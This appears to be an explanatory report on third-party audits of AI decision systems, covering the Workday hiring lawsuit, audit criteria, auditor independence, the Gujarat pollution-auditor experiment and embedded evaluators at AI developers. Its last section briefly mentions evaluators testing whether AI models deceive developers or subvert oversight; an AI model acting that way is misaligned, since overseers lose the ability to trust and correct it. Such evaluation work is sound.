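# Third-party audits of AI decisions: explanations, risk records and the conditions for a meaningful check

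## What an AI audit is and who takes part

An AI audit is a systematic, evidence-based check of an AI system against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported finding. In a third-party audit, the auditor comes from outside both the organisation that built the system and the one that uses it. Employers, banks, public agencies and hospitals use AI systems to score, rank or flag people, who usually cannot see how the system treated them or whether it treated others differently.

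### One decision, step by step

Workday, which has more than 11,500 organisations among its users, offers recruiting software with an optional feature called Candidate Skills Match. By Workday's own account, as given in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the feature identifies the skills in a job posting and an applicant's résumé, assesses how well they match, and shows the employer a rating of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A recruiter then decides whom to interview. If she has 400 applications and opens only those rated "strong" or "good", the line between "good" and "fair" becomes a threshold. Applicants below it are excluded without anyone reading their résumés, even though the software itself has not rejected them.

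Several parties share control over that outcome. The applicant writes the résumé and the employer writes the job posting, and both are inputs to the score. The vendor (the organisation that supplies the AI system) chooses the model, its training data and the rating scale. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system to make decisions about people) chooses whether to turn the feature on, and its recruiters decide how much weight to give a "fair" rating. More than one company may also have built the features. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday told the court that two different companies built the three features now in dispute and trained them on different data.

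In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, Derek Mobley alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and got none of them. Workday says that it is a software vendor and that recruiters and hiring managers, not Workday, made the decisions at issue. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claim go forward on behalf of a group, reasoning that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone on its own. Her ruling was preliminary and rested on allegations, and the court has not found that the software discriminated. In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

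An auditor has to account for the split between model and recruiter, but does not have to settle who legally "decides". Testing the model alone would miss the recruiter's threshold, and counting one employer's rejections would not show whether the model or the recruiter was responsible for them. This is the reason for the term socio-technical system, which means the model, data, staff, rules, incentives and affected people that jointly produce outcomes.

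Another part of the same case shows why the wider unit matters. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss a claim that the software can weed out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday answers that its technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits. Both could be true, because a model that is given no diagnosis can still score someone lower for two years out of work. How often this happens to disabled people depends on what employers ask for and why people stop working, which an auditor will not find in the code.

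### Criterion, evidence and finding

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that "audit" in laws and policies can mean either a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by independent outsiders with access to the data. *Auditing AI* (Aidinoff, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026), a book by eleven specialists in computing, law, policy, social science and journalism, defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to an AI system. Diakopoulos (2026) starts from the same definition in *Auditing AI Behavior*.

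On this definition, an audit needs a criterion to compare the system against, such as a legal threshold, a technical standard or a claim by the auditee, the organisation whose system the auditor examines. Workday says that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. This claim could serve as a criterion once someone has specified which groups, what counts as harm and over what period. According to NTIA's *AI System Evaluations*, a US government report, an audit should at least be able to validate claims about performance and limitations.

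Evidence is whatever bears on the criterion, such as records, measurements, test results and interviews. A finding states whether, and how far, the evidence shows that the system meets the criterion. In the Workday filings, the company says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained through the court contains no ages. If so, those records cannot support a finding about age, even if the criterion is clear.

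Workday also argues that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. An auditor should give this argument little weight as it stands, because most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence. A useful comparison would need the rates of these outcomes for similar applicants and similar jobs between the two groups of employers.

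### Transparency, explanation, audit and accountability

These four differ for the job applicant, though discussions of AI policy often conflate them. Transparency would mean that the employer discloses that it uses a matching tool and what the tool reads. She would learn from an explanation why she got a "low", perhaps because the posting asked for two skills that her résumé did not mention. An auditor might compare the ratings of applicants over and under forty and judge the difference by a criterion from age discrimination law. Accountability begins when someone with power over the employer or the vendor demands an answer and can impose a consequence.

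*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to be evaluated systematically and independently, whether or not it is transparent or explainable. For example, an auditor can compare the ratings a model gives different groups even if nobody can explain how the model produces them. Explanations alone may not reveal unequal treatment, because no single explanation compares applicants of different ages. Every applicant may receive a clear and correct reason while the tool as a whole disadvantages older people. Transparency and explanations do make an auditor's work easier, and Verma and colleagues count both as important contributors to an effective audit.

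For an audit to lead to accountability, others have to understand, use and apply the information it produces, as Diakopoulos stresses. Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2023) list the possible recipients as the auditee, the public, a regulator, or the parties to a legal proceeding. These recipients have very different powers, so the same finding can lead to a redesign in one case and no change in another.

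Some findings also raise questions that no auditor can answer. HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), a review of the MIT Press book, describes the book's example of Life Years from Transplant, a statistical system for deciding which patients should get priority for a donated kidney. Auditors measured how its results differed by age, gender, geography and race. Whether patients with more years left to live should go before those with fewer was a moral and political question, and the audit forced people to discuss it with the disparities in front of them.

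### Who audits, and with what powers

Auditors differ in what they can see and in what they can make the auditee do.

| Auditor | Can see | Can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Potentially everything: code, data, logs, colleagues | Only what management supports |
| Outsider under contract | What the contract opens | What the contract promises |
| Regulator | Systems, records and staff within its legal mandate | Disclosure, and often changes or penalties |
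| Uninvited researcher or journalist | Outputs open to any user, public records, data that users donate | Nothing, unless a law grants access |

Internal teams have the best access to the systems they audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) notes that this access allows a thorough self-assessment and produces documents that outsiders can later examine. But companies seldom share the results, and Verma and colleagues report that the public and other outsiders do not regard such audits as credible or independent. Diakopoulos prefers to call the exercise an "evaluation" or "assurance" when the people who make the product also check it. *Outsider Oversight* criticizes policy proposals in Europe and the United States for nonetheless concentrating on audits that the targeted companies commission, carry out, pay for and control.

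Where a law requires an independent audit, as New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools does, the auditee usually hires an outside auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call such a person an "external" auditor and reserve "third-party" for people the auditee has not hired, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. This report uses "third party" for both groups, since both are outside the organisations that build and use the system. The distinction still matters because the auditee is a party to the contract that sets the scope of a hired auditor's work and how closely the auditor engages with the organisation.

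Regulators can require companies to undergo audits, even under laws that never mention audits. Cen and Alur give the example of the US Federal Trade Commission, which investigates whether companies comply with the federal law on children's online privacy. European data protection authorities also have broad authority to test for compliance, but they must limit their handling of personal data to what is necessary and proportionate.

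The main strength of uninvited auditors is that they need nobody's permission. Reporters at the news organisation ProPublica, for example, examined COMPAS, a score that US courts used to predict reoffending, without being invited to. More recently, the group of Danaé Metaxa, a University of Pennsylvania computer scientist who co-wrote *Auditing AI*, asked chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude about abortion law. The group collected thousands of replies and compared them with the law in each US state. Accuracy averaged around 78%, but ranged from 99% in Vermont to 44% in North Dakota and was much lower in states with more restrictions, according to Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026).

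That audit had a firm criterion and ample evidence, and it required no cooperation because anyone can question a chatbot. But a hiring tool sits behind an employer's login, so an outsider who wants to test one must send in made-up applications or wait for records to come out through a court or regulator. Uninvited auditors also tend to start late because, as Diakopoulos observes, outsiders can examine a system before its release only if the developer invites them or a law requires it. In Europe, the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms and search engines, does give researchers special access to data.

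Metaxa defines an AI audit more narrowly than most, as an outside investigation without access to the system's internals. This definition describes much of the research well, but it would exclude most audits done under contract or statute, the kinds that employers, lenders and public agencies are most likely to commission or face.

### Where the practice comes from

Metaxa's emphasis reflects the history. When the United States passed new civil rights laws in the 1960s, social scientists needed to know whether employers and lenders obeyed them, and they couldn't find out by asking. Investigators used paired testing for both housing and jobs. Two testers who match in every relevant respect except one, such as race, apply for the same flat or the same post. A single difference in treatment might be chance, but a consistent difference over many pairs is evidence of discrimination, even if the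 testers don't know what the landlord or employer was thinking.

An early computer case followed the same logic without actors. American Airlines had built SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights, and rival airlines noticed that their flights kept going missing from its search results. The rivals compiled the evidence but had no power to change the system, and in 1983 the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, did not dispute the pattern. He testified that preferential display of the company's flights was the reason it had created the system. The parties disagreed about the criterion for judging the pattern, and a regulator had to supply one. The Board eventually banned what it termed "display bias".

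In 2014 Christian Sandvig, Karrie Karahalios and colleagues proposed auditing algorithms the way social scientists had audited landlords and employers. A researcher might replace human testers with "sock puppets", programs that pose as users and differ only in the characteristic under study. Sandvig and Karahalios later joined the collective behind *Auditing AI*, whose publisher credits members of the group with coining the term "algorithm audit" in 2014.

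AI auditing takes its name from financial auditing, which also offers a different ideal. A company under financial audit has to hand over its data, which Metaxa says makes the auditor's job much easier. Financial auditors also answer to an oversight body, which in the United States is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Companies keep their books in a form that auditors can use. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called auditing "an active process of making things auditable".

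The term "audit" has spread in AI faster than the institutions that support auditing in other fields. Costanza-Chock and colleagues found no widely used standards for AI audits in 2023. A year later, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) warned that without standard practices the quality of audits would vary, and that auditors could face liability for false assurance. For now, readers can learn very little from the statement that a system "has passed an audit" unless they know who audited it, against what criterion and on what evidence.

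### The order of work

An audit of a system like the one in Mobley's case starts by defining which decisions to examine and against which criteria. The auditor then has to secure independence from the auditee, obtain access, and confirm that the system under test is the one that handles real applicants. The next step is to review the risks that the vendor and deployer have recorded and the mitigations, or measures to reduce those risks, that they say they took. The auditor then measures errors and unequal outcomes, tests the explanations that people receive, and examines how recruiters or caseworkers use the scores in practice. After this, the auditor can check whether the mitigations work, report the findings, and come back later to see what changed. These steps can also be used to judge the laws that now require audits, and how much a third-party audit can establish even when the auditor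 does everything right.

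## Deciding what to audit and against which criteria

Whether "the tool is fair" is too vague a question to audit. Before testing anything, the auditor has to decide which unit to examine, whom it might harm, which claims to test and which criterion to apply to each claim. It helps to make these decisions in order, because each one narrows the next.

### The unit

In the recruiting example, the smallest unit to audit is the matching model. An audit of the whole tool would also cover the rating scale and the screen on which recruiters see the candidates. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* describes a hiring tool that displays candidates over several pages, so that those on the first page are far more likely to get an interview. An audit of the decision process would add the recruiter and her habit of opening only the top two ratings. An audit of the institution would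 add the employer's job requirements, its targets for recruiters and its other ways of finding staff.

The right unit to audit depends on the claim. An auditor can check a claim about a model's ratings by testing the model alone, but must examine the whole decision process to check a claim about who gets interviewed.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, explain what goes wrong when the unit is too small, using the example of a score that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Its developer might guarantee that, with certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity in treatment stays below some percentage. But judges receive the score only as a recommendation, and they decide the outcomes that matter to the defendant, which are release, bail or detention. If a judge follows the score only in some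 cases, the developer's thresholds no longer describe what happens in court. If the judge departs from it more often for one racial group, the guarantee may be worthless.

This is the "framing trap", one of five errors of abstraction that Selbst and colleagues list. They wrote for people who design models, but an auditor can make the same errors when setting an audit's scope.

| Trap | The error | What it could look like in an audit |
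|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome | Testing the score but not what judges do with it |
| Portability | Moving a solution to a social setting it was not designed for | Reusing one court's test in another court with different problems |
| Formalism | Treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness | Reporting a ratio and ignoring whether people could contest the decision |
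| Ripple effect | Ignoring how a tool changes the people and organisation around it | Assuming that judges will always use scores as they did in the first month |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best answer involves technology | Comparing two models but never the option of using neither |

No audit can include everything that influences an outcome. Selbst and colleagues suggest including at least one technical and one social element, and telling readers where the audit's boundary lies. For decisions about jobs, benefits or care, a sensible minimum is the model plus the people who act on its output. *Data Patching* (2026), a paper on data in public services, adds that someone must be able to explain or fix the problems an audit finds, and that findings may no longer hold when the system changes. The scope should therefore name the party responsible for addressing problems and the version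 of the system being audited.

### The people who might be harmed

The people most at risk, such as applicants whose résumés nobody opened, may barely appear in a deployer's records. An auditor should list the groups to compare before she sees any results, because afterwards she could easily leave out a group whose results are awkward.

Laws name some of these groups but not necessarily all. New York City's hiring law requires at least a comparison by race or ethnicity and by sex. An audit limited to those comparisons would not address the age and disability claims in Mobley's lawsuit. Error rates also miss some kinds of harm. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) points out that a system can cut administrative costs while shifting delays, paperwork and the cost of appeals onto applicants.

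### Turning a claim into a test

A vendor's claim that its matching tool is fair is too vague to test. An auditor can make it testable by specifying the group of applicants, the favourable outcome, the employer, the jobs, the period and a threshold. The claim might then become: "Among people who applied for customer service jobs at this employer between January and June 2026, the share of applicants aged forty or over rated 'strong' or 'good' was at least 80% of the share among younger applicants." The 80% threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law.

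*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes a similar step in an audit of pymetrics, a company that sold hiring software. To assess how well the company kept its commitment to fairness, the auditors broke the commitment into specific questions and used the 80% threshold to define harm.

Every part of the new claim can be challenged. A "good" rating is a favourable outcome only if recruiters open the résumés that receive it; otherwise, interview invitations would be a better measure. The claim also covers only one meaning of "fair". A tool could pass while rejecting qualified older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones, and testing for that would require a separate claim.

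Mathematics cannot settle which meaning of fairness to use. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica showed that error rates differed between racial groups, while Northpointe, which made the score, replied that it was equally accurate across them. Selbst and colleagues argue that the choice has to depend on the social setting. In a criminal case, wrongly rating someone as high risk can keep them in jail. In résumé screening, wrongly advancing an applicant means one extra interview for the employer, whereas wrongly rejecting one ends the applicant's chances.

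### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm of this kind at a large academic hospital. The researchers had its inputs and scores, the target it predicted and data on the patients' later health, a combination that outside researchers seldom get.

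The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, excluding race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict total medical costs.

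The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the programme's threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

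The algorithm would have passed an audit that checked only predictive accuracy. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, at $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5%. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues connect with poorer access to care and with how the health system treats Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore understate Black patients' needs. The industry's own review, in which the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms including this one, could not detect this problem either, because it measured accuracy by how well the algorithms predicted cost.

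The 46.5% comes from the simulation, in which the researchers swapped patients until the gap closed. Ragnedda and Ruiu wrongly present it as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. When the researchers trained new models, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% with cost as the target and 26.7% with chronic illness, so this single design choice nearly doubled the share.

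Including the doctors in the unit being audited would not have exposed the problem if the auditor had still used cost as the criterion. The doctors also did little to correct it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. A better criterion, which follows from the programme's purpose, is that patients with the same score should be equally sick, whatever their race.

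The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, and the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%. Auditors may not need this much data to notice a bad target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method called AEquity, which identified the least biased of three possible targets from a sample of 1,024 patients.

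### The criterion audit

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, auditors at BABL AI, a firm that sells audits of hiring tools, set out a procedure for "criterion audits", which are independent outside evaluations of whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other standard. Each criterion is a condition the auditor can verify or observe, and the system must meet all of them. The evidence must let the auditor reach an unambiguous opinion on each one. The criteria should be public, the auditors trained and accredited, and the results at least partly disclosed.

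In the firm's preferred version, the auditee does the testing and the auditor checks the evidence, for example by watching the auditee repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes whether the system met each criterion and certifies the overall result.

The firm wrote fourteen criteria for New York City's hiring law. Eight concern the comparison between groups, and require the audited company to define the tool, describe the data and justify what it counts as a positive outcome. Three require a person or body in the company to be accountable for the risk of bias, and to have carried out its duties before the audit. The other three require a risk assessment that covers bias. The law explicitly requires only the comparison, but the firm's auditors argue that they cannot judge whether a comparison is sound without knowing how the company manages bias.

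The procedure makes audits easier to compare and shows readers exactly where a system failed, but it cannot correct a poor standard, a limit stated in the framework. If an auditor had applied the procedure to the health-care algorithm with the actuaries' measure as the criterion, the algorithm would probably have been certified.

### A standard that leaves the important questions open

Vaguely worded criteria can do as much damage as auditing the wrong thing. Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret DNA samples, which often contain DNA from several people. An analyst enters the data and an estimate of how many people contributed. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits one explanation, usually that the suspect contributed, than another. Each laboratory has to validate the software before using it in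 criminal cases, and the 2020 standard ASB 018 lists what a validation must include.

Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, treated these validations as audits, although they are not third-party audits, because the laboratories are responsible for validating their own use of the software. The researchers found five reports in a public repository, from four laboratories and all on a program called STRmix. They extracted every requirement in the standard that used the word "shall", gave it the most permissive reading, and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. All five reports could count as compliant. The researchers then compared the reports with the goals expressed in the standard and its factsheet, and found gaps at every stage:

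- **Scope:** Two laboratories tested the software with the true number of contributors, which analysts don't know in real cases. At a third, analysts had underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software missed some true contributors as a result.
- **Criteria:** Reports called results "high" or "as expected" without having said what would be too low. One used "as expected" for false negative rates of up to 16%.
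- **Testing:** All five measured accuracy only on samples from one person, although the standard also considers simple two-person mixtures suitable.
- **Judgement:** No report used the errors it found to rule out any type of DNA sample. One described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix".
- **Documentation:** Descriptions of the test samples were often too vague for an outsider to check the conclusions.

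Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the standard's wording. The standard requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors, but in separate requirements, so a laboratory can comply without measuring how wrong estimates affect accuracy. A stricter requirement would specify who must do what. For example, the laboratory's own analysts would estimate the number of contributors, and the laboratory would measure error rates for every type of sample it intends to accept and exclude any type whose error rate exceeds a limit set in advance.

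The study cannot show how laboratories usually behave, because it covers only five reports and 91 laboratories use STRmix in the United States alone. Three of the five reports predate the standard, and only one claims to comply with it. An accreditation body might also read the requirements more strictly. But the study does establish that the wording can be read as requiring little. This matters in court because judges have excluded results from samples outside the range that a laboratory had validated, and at least one court has counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

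### Should auditors question the goal?

Ragnedda and Ruiu object that even a rigorous audit can start too late, after an institution has decided what the system is for. A statistically balanced tool can still serve a punitive welfare policy, and an audit may then lend authority to a political choice, which they call "bias laundering". They think an audit should establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors and who can contest a decision. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a comparison of software engineering with the human sciences, reports that some scholars go further and question whether some technologies should be built at all.

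Supporters of criterion audits reply that a finding needs a criterion people accepted before they knew the result, and that no such criterion exists for whether a goal is legitimate. Two competent auditors could agree on all the evidence and still disagree because of their politics, and the auditee could dismiss either finding as opinion. Selbst and colleagues, who share much of the objection, also hold that communities should define contested norms collectively. An auditor who ruled on those norms alone would take that decision away from them.

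This reply is convincing on whether a system should exist, but much weaker on who set the goal, which is mostly a matter of fact. An auditor can find out who chose cost as the target, which alternatives they considered, and what evidence they had that cost reflected need in every group. She can also borrow criteria from existing frameworks. According to Ragnedda and Ruiu, organisations using the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology are asked to document a system's purpose and decide whether to go ahead with it. An auditor can check whether an organisation took that decision, and on what grounds, without agreeing with it. Similarly, Obermeyer and colleagues did not need a view on how to ration health care, because they judged the algorithm against its stated goal.

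Who agreed to the criterion also matters. ASB 018 refers to the confidence of laboratories' "customers", which Jin and colleagues take to mean those who pay for the tests, such as prosecutors. They recommend that defence lawyers, among others, help write such standards. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to influence a system's objectives before anyone deploys it. If nobody consulted the people affected, the auditor should record this in the scope, along with the goal she took as given. Otherwise readers may take a pass as approval of the goal.

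## Making the auditor independent

Clear criteria are of little use if the auditee can pressure the auditor not to apply them. The auditee rarely needs to make an open threat, because it can hire a different firm next year, keep an awkward question out of the contract, ask for a paragraph to be cut from the report, or offer the auditor a better job. How much pressure it can apply depends on who selects the auditor, who pays, who sets the questions, who can edit or withhold the report, and who may work for whom afterwards.

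### Selection and payment

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) ranks auditors by who controls them. Self-review is at the bottom, followed by a second team under the same management, and then by a separate organisation that the auditee pays. At the top is an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone other than the auditee and has enforceable rights of access. Most third-party audits of algorithms today are one level below the top because the auditee pays for them.

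Evidence from other industries suggests that auditor independence matters. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues report that car owners who can choose their inspector choose lenient ones, and that drivers tend not to return to emissions-testing stations that give them bad results. They cite similar patterns in credit ratings, supply-chain audits and accounting.

| Who selects | Who pays | Main cost or weakness |
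|---|---|---|
| Auditee | Auditee | The auditor needs the auditee's goodwill to be hired again |
| Regulator, or a lottery among approved auditors | Auditee, at a fixed fee | Someone has to approve the auditors and set a fee that covers the work |
| Regulator or oversight board | Central fund | Someone has to raise the money and run the fund |
| The auditor herself | Grants, donations or a news organisation | She has no client to please, but usually no inside access either |

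### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these arrangements comes from a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's environmental regulator and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking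 all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A random 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- **Selection:** They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- **Payment:** A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
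- **Back-checks:** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- **Accuracy pay:** In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the 240 plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had also reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. A made-up reading in that range shows compliance without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within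 the limit.

The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at plants under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with auditors placing 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

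Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because of less water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These plants were the most likely to be penalized after an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

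Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to receive pay for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise when it began. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

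### How far the result carries over to AI

Gujarat already had certified auditors, limits on how long they could serve a plant, and penalties for lying, but false reporting was still widespread while plants chose and paid their auditors. An AI audit law that adds credentials but still lets the audited organization choose and pay its auditor may not do much better. If the fee would not cover the hours needed to extract the data, test the system and interview staff, the auditor probably skipped something.

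Back-checks would only partly work for audits of AI decisions. They worked for chimneys because two people measuring the same chimney can expect similar numbers. A second auditor with the same records could recalculate the share of older applicants whom a hiring tool rated "good", and should get exactly the same answer. But repeating the calculation would not reveal that the question was badly chosen. If two honest auditors had been asked whether the hospital algorithm in Obermeyer and colleagues' study predicted cost accurately, both would have said yes, even though cost was a poor measure of patients' medical need.

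Random assignment also requires auditors who are roughly interchangeable. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and all of them followed a standard method, but AI auditors disagree about what an audit includes. Learning how a large employer's recruiting data fit together can take weeks, so annual reassignment would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such settings.

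Finally, the pollution auditors in Gujarat could collect their own samples, while an AI auditor usually works from data that the auditee supplies. A regulator with real powers also read the pollution auditors' results. If no regulator acts on an AI auditor's report, there is little reason to expect auditees to respond as Gujarat's dirtiest plants did.

### Who sets the questions

A company that cannot influence an audit's findings may still be able to choose what the audit examines. The best-known example is the audit of pymetrics, whose software recommended job candidates based on how they played a set of computer games. The company paid for a team at Northeastern University to audit it, and Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) published the results in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. The company and the team agreed on the questions, mainly whether the software correctly carried out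 the company's own checks against the four-fifths rule. The team examined the source code and concluded that it did. The audit did not cover whether the games predict success in a job.

The researchers had protected their independence by ensuring that their funding did not depend on the result and by keeping the right to publish whatever they found. *Outsider Oversight* nonetheless criticises this "cooperative audit", as the researchers called it, because it let pymetrics help frame the questions and because the contract restricted how much the researchers could share. Several pymetrics employees, including the chief executive, also co-authored the researchers' paper.

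The safeguards covered payment and the suppression of results but not the scope of the audit, and a company that has agreed to every question has less need to suppress an answer. However, cooperation gave the researchers access to source code that no uninvited auditor would have seen. Their finding is reasonable evidence on the question they asked, but it is not evidence that the tool selects people well or fairly in any broader sense.

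HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, kept more control over its audit. It hired the consultancy ORCAA, which reviewed the documentation of only one assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. HireVue presented the results to the public itself and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report.

The main alternatives are to have a law, a regulator or an oversight board set the questions. Questions set by law are hard for the auditee to weaken, but they tend to be narrow and may miss whatever is unusual about a particular system. A workable compromise is to let the auditee explain its system and comment on the proposed scope, give the auditor the final decision on scope, and publish any question that the auditee refused.

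### Evaluators inside AI companies

Since October 2026, two leading AI developers have given outside evaluators internal access. They study risks from the most advanced models, such as whether a model would deceive its developers, rather than decisions about applicants or patients. But the terms of their work show in unusual detail how a company and an outside evaluator can divide control over questions, access and publication.

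The argument for embedding evaluators in a company is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some serious risks arise while a company is using a model internally, before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

| Evaluator | Company | Agreed work |
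|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments, with employee-like access |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models subvert oversight, and whether safeguards would notice |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training |

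Anthropic went furthest in giving evaluators access. Six employees of METR, a non-profit, work there with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, but Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that it cannot veto publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets the condition that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

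OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the company's pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI and the evaluators agree on what access each assessment needs, which can include source code, training data and unreleased models. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has a team there for six weeks. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's work, and that other researchers thought the limits might prevent a definitive finding.

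### Redactions and other limits on publication

Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a serious restriction, because staff often know what the documents leave out. In return, Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI has declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of the agreement.

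A report published in November 2026 shows why these rights matter. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, said the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White declined to give the committee the full version and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

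The auditor can at least tell readers whether the redactions removed anything important to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. For audits of decisions about people, a stronger arrangement would be to send an unredacted copy to a regulator bound by confidentiality. The auditee would then face some risk of a leak, but it could no longer decide alone what counts as confidential.

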